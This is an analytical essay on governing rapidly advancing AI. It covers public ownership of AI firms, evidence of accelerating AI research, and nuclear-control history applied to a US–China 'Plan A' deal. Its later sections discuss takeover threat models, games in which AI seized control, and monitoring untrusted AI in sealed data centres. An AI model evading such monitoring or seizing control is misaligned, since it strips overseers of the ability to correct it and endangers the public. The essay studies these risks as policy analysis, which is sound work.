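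The Sanders bill partly addresses this objection because it covers data centres and chips as well as models, so a company could not escape public ownership by depending on a privately owned supplier. But shareholders mostly vote on directors and mergers, not on which model to train next. A public director who relies on the company's staff to explain that decision may have little influence over it.

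A clause meant to protect competition could limit the commission further. It bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct. If the commission wanted three rival laboratories to delay the same dangerous type of model, opponents could argue that this broke the rule. The commission might then be able to slow down only one laboratory while the other two overtook it. To give Americans "the ability to slow it down", as Sanders wants, Congress would probably need to pass a separate safety law that applied to everyone.

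Other socialists want the workers affected by AI to make the decisions. The bill reserves one of the seven seats for a labour representative and instructs the commission to promote worker welfare along with public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. It doesn't rank these goals or give workers a vote on how their own employers use AI. A nurse whose hospital replaced half its staff with software would own a tiny part of the software company but have no say in the hospital's decision.

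The World Socialist Web Site's *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"* (2026) rejects the plan entirely, calling it a bailout that would prop up the companies' inflated share prices and tie the companies more closely to the American military. The conservative writer Kimball (2026) similarly complains in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have a reason never to let the companies fail.

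The bill's text, published after the socialist article, bans using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. But Congress could still use other money, and an official could still award the company a generous contract. The temptation to help would grow with the public's stake, because a 10% fall in the companies' value would cost the public $70 billion if it owned 5% of them and $700 billion if it owned half. Norway's oil fund largely avoids this conflict of interest because it buys shares abroad, in companies that Norway's government mostly doesn't regulate.

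### Would investment fall?

In theory, an unexpected tax that is never repeated does little harm to investment, because it falls on things people have already built. This is an advantage of taking the whole stake at once. The Sanders bill would not quite be a one-time tax, however, because companies would keep paying after the first transfer.

Whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number free. For example, if a half-publicly-owned company worth $200 billion after the first transfer sold new shares to raise $10 billion for a data centre, it would have to give the fund as many shares as it sold.

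| Owner | Before | If the data centre adds $10 billion | If it adds $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $100 billion | $105 billion | $110 billion |
| Existing private owners | $100 billion | $95 billion | $100 billion |
| New investors | 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | $200 billion | $210 billion | $220 billion |

The existing private owners lose unless the data centre is worth at least twice what it cost. They would do better to borrow the money or use the company's profits, since neither requires new shares. That might suit a rich company, but a young one with no profits usually has to sell shares to grow. The rule also applies to shares that companies give their staff as pay. The simplest fix would be to exempt shares sold for cash at a fair price and let the public's percentage fall slowly, though the fund would then lose its blocking vote unless it bought more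 shares.

The $200 million sales threshold would also create a sudden loss for owners. A start-up worth $2 billion would owe nothing with sales of $199 million, but its owners would lose $1 billion when sales passed $200 million. Because the test counts sales rather than profits, a company could cross the threshold while losing money. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, also objects that the bill would create a whole new system of regulation for the industry. A tax that rose gradually with a company's size would remove the sudden loss without giving up public ownership.

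### Political misuse and the law

Four commissioners from one party could presumably outvote the other three and so control half the votes in every large American AI company. A president might press them to favour friendly companies or to give the government special access to a model. The limits on dismissal offer some protection, but in 2025 Trump dismissed members of other commissions who had similar safeguards.

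Sanders replies that fewer than a dozen executives make these decisions today and the public can't remove any of them. The commission would have to publish its votes every three months, and it could own no more than half of a company that paid its tax properly. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. These are reasonable arguments for public shareholding, but they don't require a single body to hold every share. Congress could divide the shares among several funds with separately chosen managers, or stagger the commissioners' terms so that no president appointed most of them at once.

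The bill's legality is also uncertain. The bill describes the transfer as an excise, a tax on an activity, perhaps because the US constitution makes direct taxes on property very hard to levy. Companies would probably argue that taking half their equity is a seizure, for which the constitution requires compensation. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, notes that the bill would override the director or shareholder votes usually required to issue new shares.

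American courts have seldom treated a tax as a seizure, but they have had little reason to consider one like this. Norway's Supreme Court upheld the state's claim to private power stations because their owners had accepted the terms when they took their licences. Existing AI companies never agreed to such terms, although a company that grew past the threshold after the law passed would have known the terms in advance. Altman's voluntary donation would avoid most of the legal risk but would let the companies choose the terms.

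### What would remain to be built

A single transfer could settle who owns the shares, who receives half the dividends and who can block a merger or a new director. Companies would also be unable to reduce what they owed by buying back shares or by moving their headquarters abroad while keeping their managers in the United States.

Even if the public took its stake at once, a later Congress could cancel the fund's shares and leave the private owners with the whole of each company again. By Sanders's estimate of the fund's value, that would be worth $7 trillion to them, so they would have an enormous incentive to campaign for repeal. But 340 million people would stand to lose a yearly payment. Whether they defended the fund might depend on whether the first payments were closer to $1,000 or to $200. Swedes had felt little benefit from their wage-earner funds and did not save them.

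Creating the commission would take longer than acquiring the shares. The president would have 30 days to nominate each commissioner after receiving a list of candidates, but the bill sets no deadline for congressional leaders to supply the lists or for the Senate to vote. The fund could therefore own half the industry before anyone had the authority to vote its shares.

The commissioners would need staff who could tell whether a laboratory's safety tests are any good. The bill caps staff pay at a government rate of less than $200,000 a year, a small fraction of what leading AI researchers earn. It also bars anyone who worked for a covered company in the previous two years from becoming a commissioner. The ban protects the commission's independence but excludes many of the people who know most about the technology.

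Bernstein warned that towns which suddenly seized local businesses would have to lease them to people who could run them. A new commission could likewise depend on the companies' managers, approving whatever they recommended until it had learned enough to disagree. Congress could reduce that risk by setting up the commission a year or two before the transfer, with the right to inspect the companies and attend board meetings but not yet to vote.

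## Does the comparison change when the technology moves fast?

Having a commission spend a year or two learning its job before it can vote is sensible if the industry will change little in that time. AI may change a lot, which is a common reason for wanting one decisive step instead. But "fast" can describe how quickly researchers invent better systems, how quickly people adopt them, or how quickly their owners gain power over everyone else. The evidence from 2026 suggests that these are happening at different speeds.

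### Invention

The most detailed evidence about invention comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

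The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

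METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

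Public data also suggest acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of it in three of four measures. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index, above what the earlier trend predicted. *METR Time Horizons* measures the length of tasks AI can complete, judged by the time a person would need, and finds that this length has recently doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see one jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clear only when the company's internal models are included.

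Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice the research. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment. A model's capability depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four without adding compute any faster, the algorithms must contribute three. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the researchers' work, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much work.

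Cotra estimates that doubling progress in capability takes four to nine times as much research labour, or perhaps ten times because researchers have already made the easiest discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The effect on ordinary workplaces may be smaller than the effect on capability.

### Adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradualism depends heavily on that last possibility. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate stages, each with its own speed limit. They therefore expect the largest economic effects to take decades. A hospital can buy a model in a day, but it may need years to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for errors and learn when to distrust the model's answers.

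They have kept this view as the models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep rising quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They see this as a reason to ask how trials could become faster, not as proof that nothing will change.

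Evidence from late 2026 mostly supports them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) describes AI as "still a rounding error in everyday life". But near-daily use has more than doubled, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026).

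AI research is an exception, because the people who build the models can use them immediately. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the work of improving AI. AI has not fully automated that work. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, and Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by AI agents.

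### Gains in power

Slow adoption protects the public only if a company needs customers to become powerful, and Davidson doubts that it would. In Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson*, he argues that during very rapid progress a company might keep its best systems for its own research to outpace its competitors. A few hundred or a few thousand people might then control an enormously powerful technology that most people didn't know about.

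He considers improvement through software alone the most politically destabilising kind, because it requires no new data centres that outsiders could notice. He puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, at about 50% within five years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that such a process could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Governments would face decisions about new weapons and AI-enabled dictatorship in quick succession, and many would be hard to reverse.

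Nobody can measure power directly, but money and compute are rough substitutes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how much work the world's chips could do running AI agents. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of global compute since 2022 has gone to the United States.

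An industry can grow this fast without gaining power over a government. But if money and compute do bring power, the industry could gain it well before AI has changed most people's jobs. A legislature might therefore have decades to decide how schools should use AI, but only a year or two to decide who may direct a system that does AI research.

### How long a correction takes

Whether a year or two is enough depends on how long an institution takes to notice a problem, decide on a remedy and put it into effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission gained powers to enforce the law's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, in August 2026. That took more than five years, not counting the time the Commission needed to notice the problem and draft a proposal.

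The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, especially after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The correction took 44 months, counting from ChatGPT's release.

American states have moved faster. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, takes effect in January 2027, 22 months after its introduction in March 2025. In California, about 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and the date SB 53 took effect.

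If a quantity doubles every D months and a correction takes T months to take effect, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) in the meantime. The table applies this formula to a slow and a fast technology, using the real cycles and an invented 36-month one.

| Correction | Length | Growth if it doubles every 24 months | Growth if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's Panic Act | 2 months | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
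| New York's RAISE Act | 22 months | 1.9-fold | 13-fold |
| Invented example | 36 months | 2.8-fold | 64-fold |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 63 months | 6.2-fold | About 1,450-fold |

Six months is a realistic doubling time for parts of the AI industry. Todd's revenue figure for 2025 implies a doubling about every five and a half months, as does Li's estimate for the capacity to run agents. If a technology's doubling time halves, its growth factor over each correction cycle is squared. For example, over a 36-month cycle, a technology grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every 24 months and eightfold if it doubles every 12.

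These numbers can overstate the problem, because 64 times as much computing capacity doesn't necessarily do 64 times as much harm. If each doubling added the same amount of harm, the fast technology would add four times as much as the slow one during a 36-month cycle, because it would double six times instead of one and a half. But harm could also grow faster than capacity, for example if a system could do something dangerous that no earlier system could.

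The delays aren't all due to democratic debate either. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, so more than half of the 22 months came after the decision. The EU's AI Act came into force two years before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Such waiting periods give companies and regulators time to prepare, but a legislature could shorten them without cutting any hearings.

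### Schedules that keep up

A programme that takes control in fixed yearly steps falls behind when the technology speeds up. Under the Meidner plan, a company would typically issue new shares equal to 2% of its existing shares each year, so the public would own 9.4% of the company after five years (1 - 1.02⁻⁵). That might be acceptable in an industry that changes slowly, but five years could cover most of the important decisions about AI. For the public to own half the company in five years, the yearly rate would have to be 14.9% (1.149⁵ ≈ 2).

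Meidner tied his plan to profits, which makes it more adaptable than a fixed 2%. If a company's profits rose from 10% to 40% of its equity, a fifth of those profits would rise from 2% to 8% of equity. The public would then own half after about nine years (1.08⁹ ≈ 2) instead of 35, without a new law.

Profits are a poor measure for AI, however, because many AI companies don't make any. A profit-based scheme would give the public nothing while a company was spending heavily to build a lead. A legislature could use a measure that grows earlier, such as computing capacity. Suppose each company issued the public new shares equal to 7% of its existing ones whenever its computing capacity doubled. The public would own about half the company after ten doublings, whether they took 20 years or five.

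Compute has drawbacks too. A company might rent chips through another business to hide its growth, and the rule would miss progress that came from better software. But a schedule linked to growth in compute at least doesn't require lawmakers to guess how fast the technology will move.

### From "fast" to "decisive"

The argument that a fast technology calls for a decisive intervention goes roughly like this:

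1. The technology changes faster than democratic institutions can correct their mistakes.
2. A series of small measures will therefore fall further and further behind.
3. One large act can settle the matter before that happens.
4. Therefore society should act decisively.

The third premise is the weakest. Somebody has to design the large act, obtain authority for it and carry it out, and a fast technology leaves less time to do so. Suppose a government takes 18 months to prepare a complete settlement for an industry that doubles in size every 6 months. When the settlement takes effect, the industry will be eight times as large as when planning began. If the government could take three smaller 6-month steps, the industry would only double during each one, and later steps could correct earlier ones.

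Smaller steps aren't always quicker, although this comparison assumes they are. Norway's Panic Act took only about two months because it left the permanent rules for later. A halt to dangerous AI would have a similar advantage, since a legislature can forbid a kind of system without knowing how to run it. Enforcing the ban would still take preparation. A transfer of ownership takes longer because the new owners need both the shares and people who can supervise the companies. Speed may be most dangerous for a leap forward, since the developer would have less time to check that a powerful system was under control.

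Mistakes also do more harm when a technology grows quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman found that faster growth increases the loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. Faster growth would also increase the harm from a permanent settlement that gave control to the wrong people, because their power would grow along with the technology.

Speed strengthens the case for decisive action if somebody might gain permanent control before a gradual programme finishes. The following example uses invented numbers to weigh that risk against the risk of a mistake. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that somebody gains permanent control, until society has put its own controls in place. A gradual programme takes six years and makes no lasting mistakes. A decisive act takes one year but has a 25% chance of being a permanent mistake, or 50% if the government rushes its preparation. The table gives the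 chance of avoiding both bad outcomes.

| Yearly chance that somebody gains permanent control | Gradual, six years | Gradual, three years | Decisive, well prepared | Decisive, rushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 94% | 74% | 49% |
| 6% | 69% | 83% | 71% | 47% |
| 10% | 53% | 73% | 68% | 45% |
| 15% | 38% | 61% | 64% | 43% |

The well-prepared act becomes better than the six-year programme once the yearly danger passes about 5.6%, and the rushed act does so at about 13%. If a faster technology raised the yearly danger from 2% to 10% but also forced the government to rush, the gradual programme would still be better, though both would do worse than before. If the gradual programme were cut to three years, it would be better than even the well-prepared act until the danger reached about 13%.

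Nobody knows the real probabilities, and a gradual programme can also lead to lasting mistakes. But anyone who argues that fast-moving technology calls for decisive action should explain why haste would not also make that action worse.

### Who gains when decisions must be quick?

Speed can also change who makes decisions. The political theorist William Scheuerman examined this in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004). In traditional liberal theory, legislators deliberate slowly and write general rules for the future, judges look back at what people have already done, and the executive (presidents, ministers and their officials) deals with events as they happen.

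This arrangement works reasonably well if laws stay useful for many years. When society changes quickly, laws go out of date sooner and legislators struggle to foresee what they should cover, so they pass vague laws and let officials fill in the details. In a crisis, a president who can decide in an hour looks better suited to act than an assembly that needs months. Scheuerman regards this shift of power to the executive as a danger to liberal democracy, partly because a quick decision by a few people may be badly informed.

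In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow describes a January 2026 Pentagon directive that requires the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Officials could set this rule without a new law from Congress. Enow rejects the idea that a country must choose between speed and democracy. She points out that rapid deployment can go badly wrong without independent scrutiny, as it did in China, where false positives from COVID-tracking apps trapped many people in lockdowns.

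Scheuerman's reasoning may apply even more strongly to companies. The chief executive of an AI company can start a new training run without consulting the public, and often knows more about the system than any official. If slow legislatures leave a question undecided, a company may decide it before a president can.

### Powers granted in advance

A legislature could respond by deciding in advance what officials may do. Enow suggests that elected representatives set broad limits and let standing bodies of experts make rapid technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review. The EU has partly done this, since the Commission can now use its powers over general-purpose models without waiting for another law. The next correction may therefore be much quicker if the law already covers the problem.

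Many problems fall outside the Act's scope. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the European think tank CFG, lists defence, disruption to jobs and the concentration of power among them. It adds that the Act will be difficult to amend and may commit institutions to a path that doesn't suit the way AI develops. Ball had a similar worry about early rules in the United States. Giving officials broad powers would cover more unforeseen problems, but it would also take decisions away from legislators, as Scheuerman feared.

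A legislature can limit that risk by separating the power to act quickly from the power to act permanently. For example, it could let a regulator suspend the use of a dangerous model for 60 days and require a vote to extend the suspension. The regulator could correct problems within days, while elected representatives would still decide the long-term policy. This would work less well against something that cannot be undone in 60 days, such as the publication of a model's weights.

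### Rules that wait for a trigger

A law can specify what will happen when a measurement passes a certain level, rather than leave the timing to officials. Legislators could agree on a rule while the danger still seemed distant, and it would take effect early if the technology moved faster than they expected. The rule would not take effect if the technology stalled, so a false alarm about AI's progress would do little harm.

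Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of this kind, though no legislature voted on it. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration.

In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) had found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already passed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

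The disagreement shows how hard it is to write a good trigger. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the old rate, just short of double, but its range of 1.1 to 2.9 runs from clearly within the limit to clearly over it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Once models get nearly every question on a test right, the test can no longer show how much they are improving.

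Training compute is easier to count, and both the EU's law and the Sanders bill set a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. But CFG cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the compute two years later, and would escape the rule unless somebody lowered the threshold. The legislature could write a yearly reduction into the law or let an independent body adjust the threshold.

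Uncertain measurements are also a reason to set a trigger well below the dangerous level. If a law required outside inspection at 1.5 times the old rate, METR's main estimate would be enough to trigger it. An unnecessary inspection would do far less harm than an unnecessary halt, so the mildest measures should have the lowest triggers. An independent body would need access to the evidence, including material that Anthropic can now redact from public reports. Otherwise the regulated company would largely decide when the rules began to apply.

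### Faster deliberation

AI might also help democratic institutions keep up. Davidson imagines two governments explaining their military, political and economic needs to AI systems, which explore thousands of possible arms agreements. The systems could propose one within a day, and human leaders would decide whether to accept it. He prefers this to giving one trusted leader the power to act quickly, an option he considers extremely dangerous.

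The benefit depends on how much of the delay AI can remove. Suppose 12 months of a 36-month cycle are spent on research and drafting, and the rest on hearings, votes and the time people need to comply. If AI did the research and drafting ten times as fast, the cycle would fall to about 25 months. With a 6-month doubling time, the technology would grow about 18-fold before the remedy took effect, instead of 64-fold. Even faster AI could save only about one more month.

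Some of the remaining delay is part of what makes the process democratic, because voters need time to hear about a proposal, argue about it and change their minds. Legislators would also need to trust the systems that advised them. If those systems came from the companies the legislators wanted to regulate, faster drafting could increase the companies' influence. Several independent advisers and published reasoning would reduce this danger, though people would still need time to read the material.

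### Slowing the technology

Slowing the technology helps in the same way as speeding up the institution. If the institution takes 36 months to correct a problem, lengthening the technology's doubling time from 6 months to 12 reduces growth before the remedy from 64-fold to eightfold. To achieve the same reduction without slowing the technology, the institution would have to halve its correction time to 18 months. Slowing down therefore appeals most to people who think voters and legislators are already moving about as quickly as they can.

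Kapoor and colleagues agree that slower change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Slowing the development of the most capable systems need not delay the adoption of useful ones that already exist, so the distinction between invention and adoption matters here too.

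Davidson doesn't think it is time for a pause yet, but he expects that a co-ordinated one may soon become necessary. He wants governments to prepare an international agreement beforehand, because negotiations begun during a crisis could take too long.

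## Can one international agreement buy time for gradual control?

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed an international authority to control the most dangerous parts of every country's nuclear industry, including its own. The talks failed within months, and weaker agreements followed over the next half-century. In July 2026 a group of AI forecasters proposed a single deal between the United States and China that would give both countries about ten more years to learn how to control AI.

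### One owner for the dangerous parts

Early in 1946 the State Department asked a board of consultants how the world could keep atomic energy peaceful. The board's leading scientist was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) presents the board's plan as "a place to begin".

The consultants didn't trust a ban backed only by inspections. The same plant can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess which one its owner intended to make. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own every uranium mine and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. Countries could still run power stations under licence, using "denatured" uranium that the consultants wrongly thought nobody could turn into a bomb.

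Sole ownership would make cheating easier to spot, because anyone else who ran a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for. The authority would also do its own research, since inspectors who fell behind the science would miss new ways to cheat. It would spread its plants across many countries so that no single country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed.

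*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the plan changed before it reached the UN. President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present it. Baruch gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining and added swift punishment for violators. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he insisted that no great power should be able to veto that punishment in the Security Council. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal that put disarmament first.

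| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The international authority | The international authority | Each country |
| When the US gives up its bombs | In stages, once the authority exists | Once the controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who punishes violators | No automatic punishment | The UN, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws |

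### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In December 1946 ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto because the plan was useless without Soviet co-operation.

The American commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, had already compared the Soviet difficulty to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: the Americans didn't know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of uranium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal one of these secrets at the start. The United States could then abandon the plan and keep its bombs.

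Suppose the finished system was worth 10 to the Soviet Union, but it would lose 20 if it revealed its secrets and the Americans then walked away. It should begin only if it thought the Americans were more than two-thirds likely to finish (10p - 20(1 - p) > 0). If the opening step risked a loss of only 5, any chance above one-third would be enough. A plan that starts with small concessions on both sides therefore needs less trust, though it takes longer to complete.

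Better staging might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several separate problems might have been enough to defeat it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. American commanders wanted the bomb to defend Europe. Many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years, although two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mostly for propaganda. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister didn't necessarily want an agreement.

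The veto got more attention than it deserved. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates privately called Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic", but if a great power had broken the treaty, the others could have gone to war with or without a vote. The order of the steps mattered more than the veto. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers have drawn a similar lesson for AI: a country won't see a proposal as fair if it makes a rival's lead permanent.

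### The agreements that came later

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Together, the United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Countries built nuclear control through a series of separate agreements. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. In 1957 this led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) points out that prospectors had by then found too much uranium for anyone to control every mine. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. The treaty recognised five nuclear powers and committed them to negotiate disarmament.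 From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also limited their own arsenals.

Governments corrected this system several times after it failed. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, so countries that exported nuclear equipment agreed on stricter rules. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while officially complying with inspections. In 1997 the IAEA approved a protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites in countries that accept it.

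In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. As of 2026, nine countries have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But the blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

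This is a fairly good record for piecemeal control, but it depended on the world surviving the 22 years between the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI may also be harder to limit, because there is no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it can retaliate, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept ceilings.

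### How Plan A would work

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group intends it as a recommendation. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the reasoning in his introduction.

The deal begins in 2029, when an American president who fears losing control of AI proposes joint regulation to China. AI development stops for about six months while inspectors begin work. The two governments control the few factories that make advanced AI chips, and they trace existing chips through sales records and the heavy electricity use of large data centres. The paper estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. All these chips go into licensed data centres that both countries can inspect, so a large group of AI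 chips anywhere else would be evidence of cheating, much as an unlicensed uranium plant would have been under the Baruch Plan.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo proposes letting companies keep developing AI but requiring them to publish how they train it. He says this would expose dangerous methods and any secret loyalties in the AI. Customers' conversations would stay private. The two countries in the agreement would each regulate their own companies and jointly raise a shared limit on AI's capabilities.

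In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts. These systems might not be trustworthy, so operators would keep them in sealed data centres, where other companies' AI systems and human staff would watch them. Huge numbers of these systems would work on alignment, and development would stay paused for as long as that took. By then only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs. The government would pay everyone a dividend, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035, because AI would have made the economy so much larger.

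Around 2040, once researchers were confident that AI was aligned, governments would give it control over a few extreme powers, such as launching nuclear weapons. Elected leaders would still make policy, but an AI would refuse to help a president who attempted a coup.

Plan A also includes measures in case the deal collapses. Data centres would multiply while it lasted, so a race that began afterwards could move much faster than today's. If the number of chips doubled every year for six years, the race would start with 64 times as many. Plan A therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new data centres. They could do this with remote switches, or the United States could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival's troops could reach them without invading a great power. Plan A is designed to leave nobody with the new data centres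 after a collapse, whereas Oppenheimer's group wanted every country to keep a fair share of the nuclear plants.

### What its authors expect

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks even then there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He still prefers Plan A because he believes humans would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race.

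He thinks the plan's most likely cause of failure is regulators approving a dangerous system by mistake, especially in the first few years. The next most likely cause is a breakdown between the two countries, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan.

His team has run about 100 role-playing exercises on these possibilities. Around ten began with the United States and China already interested in such a deal, and those went much better on average. But in roughly two games the players restricted chips without making research public. They learned little about alignment, a new American administration lifted the limits, and AI took over. In another game the AI was aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

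Games like these can reveal weaknesses in a plan, but they can't measure how likely each outcome is, since the players may share the organisers' assumptions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's authors, who thinks the plan would hold up reasonably well even if governments carried out only part of it. The failed games still raise doubts about this claim. The result may depend on which part they carry out, as it did for the countries that got stuck halfway through economic reform in the 1990s.

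Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about how the decisive intervention should begin. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies through ordinary domestic laws before asking China to match it, partly because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already accepted some restrictions. One early rule might let companies use no more than 20% of their computing power for research.

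### Does it leave room for trial and error?

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to detailed plans for something as complicated as AI and the economy. He prefers the trial and error that societies have always used, except for a few dangers such as engineered diseases. He points out that if developers had stopped in 2019 at GPT-2, an early language model, people would understand much less about AI than they do now.

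He also thinks the plan would strengthen the state by giving governments equipment to monitor data centres and the power to shut most of them down. A later government could use the same powers for repression, and he notes that states have committed far more of history's horrors than companies have.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that Plan A is the best chance for muddling through to work. In a race, developers might have a few months to test ways of aligning superintelligence. Under Plan A, they would have ten more years, and outside researchers could study the published results. The paper also argues that the plan would give the government little new power, because an American president can already take over a company's work in an emergency or block its exports.

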